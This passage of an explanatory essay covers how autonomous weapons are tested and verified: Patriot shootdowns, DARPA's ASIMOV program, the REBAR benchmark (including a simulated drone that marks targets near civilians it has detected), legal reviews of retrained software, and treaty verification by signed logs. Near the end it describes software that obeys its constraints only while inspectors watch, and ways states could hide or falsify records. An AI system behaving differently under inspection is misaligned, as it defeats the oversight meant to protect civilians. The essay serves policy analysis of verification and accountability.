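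The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic mode of operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 missions is a rate of about 1 in 20,000, which sounds very low but can still kill people. The risk per encounter was higher, because many of those flights never came near a battery. The board also found that the weakness in identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in many training exercises, so more trials would not have helped much unless someone acted on the results. Patriot's software may have followed its classification rules exactly, and if so, proving that it obeyed them would not have saved the Tornado.

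### Scoring ethics in simulation

ASIMOV, a program run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to measure how well autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms. It also aims to measure how hard each situation is, so that a good score in a crowded town counts for more than one in an empty desert. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the program develops benchmarks and demonstrates them virtually, but does not build autonomous systems.

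DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month program, which should be ending around now if work began soon after the awards.

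One contractor, the software company Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million to lead a team of companies and universities. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), published in May, appears to report the team's results. The paper credits DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but its contributors come largely from the organizations on Kitware's team.

REBAR breaks five Pentagon principles for AI, including "responsible" and "governable", into 135 things that a simulator can measure. Diller and colleagues used it to test a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked it as a target. They varied the surroundings, including the number of civilians and their distance from the target, to create 215 set-ups.

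The drone recognized civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that were close to civilians, even in easy set-ups. Measuring only mission success would not have revealed this problem. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilian bystanders are likely. Better cameras would probably not solve the problem, because the drone had detected the civilians but failed to take them into account.

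A drone's REBAR score can rise when it fails a test, so a buyer needs to read the score together with a separate confidence figure. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the tests the drone passed. A failed test is left out of the score and lowers the confidence figure. In one of the paper's examples, a drone passes all three tests and scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. In the next run, it fails the easiest test, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 66 percent.

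The 215 set-ups are also too few to rule out rare failures. A drone that passed all of them could still fail up to about 1.4 percent of the time, assuming independent trials. Diller and colleagues add that simulation cannot test whether a hardware kill switch works or whether a drone can withstand physical tampering, so REBAR leaves out much of what peer disabling would require.

Other proposed tests leave out perception. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests running a digital copy of an autonomous weapon through generated scenarios, but assumes that the weapon recognizes targets correctly and can score proportionality reliably.

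### Reviewing weapons whose software changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review or require states to publish the result.

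A legal review of a rifle can remain valid for decades, but a drone's recognition software may change every month. Even a small change in training can alter which objects the software mistakes for trucks. The main American directive on autonomous weapons requires further testing after a system changes, to make sure its safety features still work. It is harder to decide which changes also call for a new legal review.

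*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's rules for buying software lack clear triggers for detecting drift in a model's performance, retraining the model or reauthorizing it. Officials may therefore treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering the exact state of each weapon's model and tying the legal review to that state. An unauthorized learning update would then be grounds for withdrawing the weapon's authorization or narrowing its permitted uses. This would show which version the lawyers had approved. But the system would detect a change only at the next verification, and the weapon could be used before then. A mismatch also doesn't show whether a change is serious, because correcting a spelling mistake in a log message changes the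 software's fingerprint as much as removing a rule does.

It would make sense to match the amount of new work to what the change could break:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new site on the protected map | Wrong coordinates | A comparison with the source map |
| A new rule of engagement | Conflicts with existing rules, or a breach of the law | Model checking and a legal check of the new rule |
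| Retrained recognition software | New errors with any kind of object | The full set of trials and the legal review |
| New voting or shut-off software | Wrongful shutdowns, or bad drones that stay armed | Swarm verification and flight tests |
| Learning during a mission | Errors that nobody has tested for | No review can finish in time, so designers should switch this off |

Retraining requires more new testing than any other routine change because, strictly speaking, the count of successful trials restarts at zero. An army that updates its software every month and wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would need 30,000 new trials each month. Evidence from earlier versions could reduce that number, but only if engineers can justify assuming that the new version behaves similarly. When an update is urgent, an army may have to choose between flying with a known security flaw and flying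 with a fix it has barely tested.

### Verifying another state's weapons

A treaty could require states to build constraints into their weapons, but each state would want evidence that the others had complied. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, but software is much harder to inspect because a state can show them one program and load a different one hours later.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. States would keep sealed records as evidence that a person had controlled each attack. A similar system could check constraints:

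1. The weapon records its sensor data, the rules it tested and the result, then signs the record.
2. The state calculates a fingerprint of the record, after adding a random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and immediately deposits the fingerprint with an international body.
3. The record itself stays secret.
4. If somebody alleges an unlawful attack, the state opens the record for that attack alone. Inspectors recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one on deposit.

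A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the deposit, but the record could have been false from the start if the state ran software that writes false records. A state could also fail to deposit any record of an attack it wanted to hide. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own record unless it transmits a copy first, which is a problem for drones that keep radio silence.

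Englert and colleagues make forgery harder by giving each weapon its own secret signing key in tamper-resistant hardware. The manufacturer or owner would register the matching public key with an authority. But the weapons' signed logs would be publicly readable, and armies would be unlikely to accept that because the logs could reveal what the sensors can detect and where the weapons have flown.

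Secrecy makes verification harder even before an attack. An enemy that learns that a drone never fires within 500 meters of a hospital can park its trucks inside that distance, and one that obtains the recognition software can design patterns to fool it. States could reduce this risk by disclosing the rules that come directly from the law, such as the protection of hospitals, and keeping the exact margins and the recognition software secret. Inspectors would then have little evidence about whether the weapon could apply the disclosed rules.

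Shared tests might provide some of that evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about AI development, not weapons, cites the START I treaty as a precedent for tests under outside oversight. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share data from their missile flight tests. States could similarly let foreign inspectors choose a drone's test scenarios and watch the results.

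Software constraints are harder to verify than a missile's range, which is difficult to hide during a full flight, because software can be written to follow its constraints only while inspectors are present. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated this way for years by detecting emissions tests and reducing their pollution until the tests ended. Inspectors could make this harder by picking drones at random from operational units and checking their software fingerprints before and after the test, though a state could still change the software after the inspectors left.

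In wartime, wreckage may provide better evidence than inspections, as unencrypted Russian drones did in Ukraine. But encryption that keeps an enemy from studying a captured drone would also make it harder for outsiders to learn which rules the drone carried.
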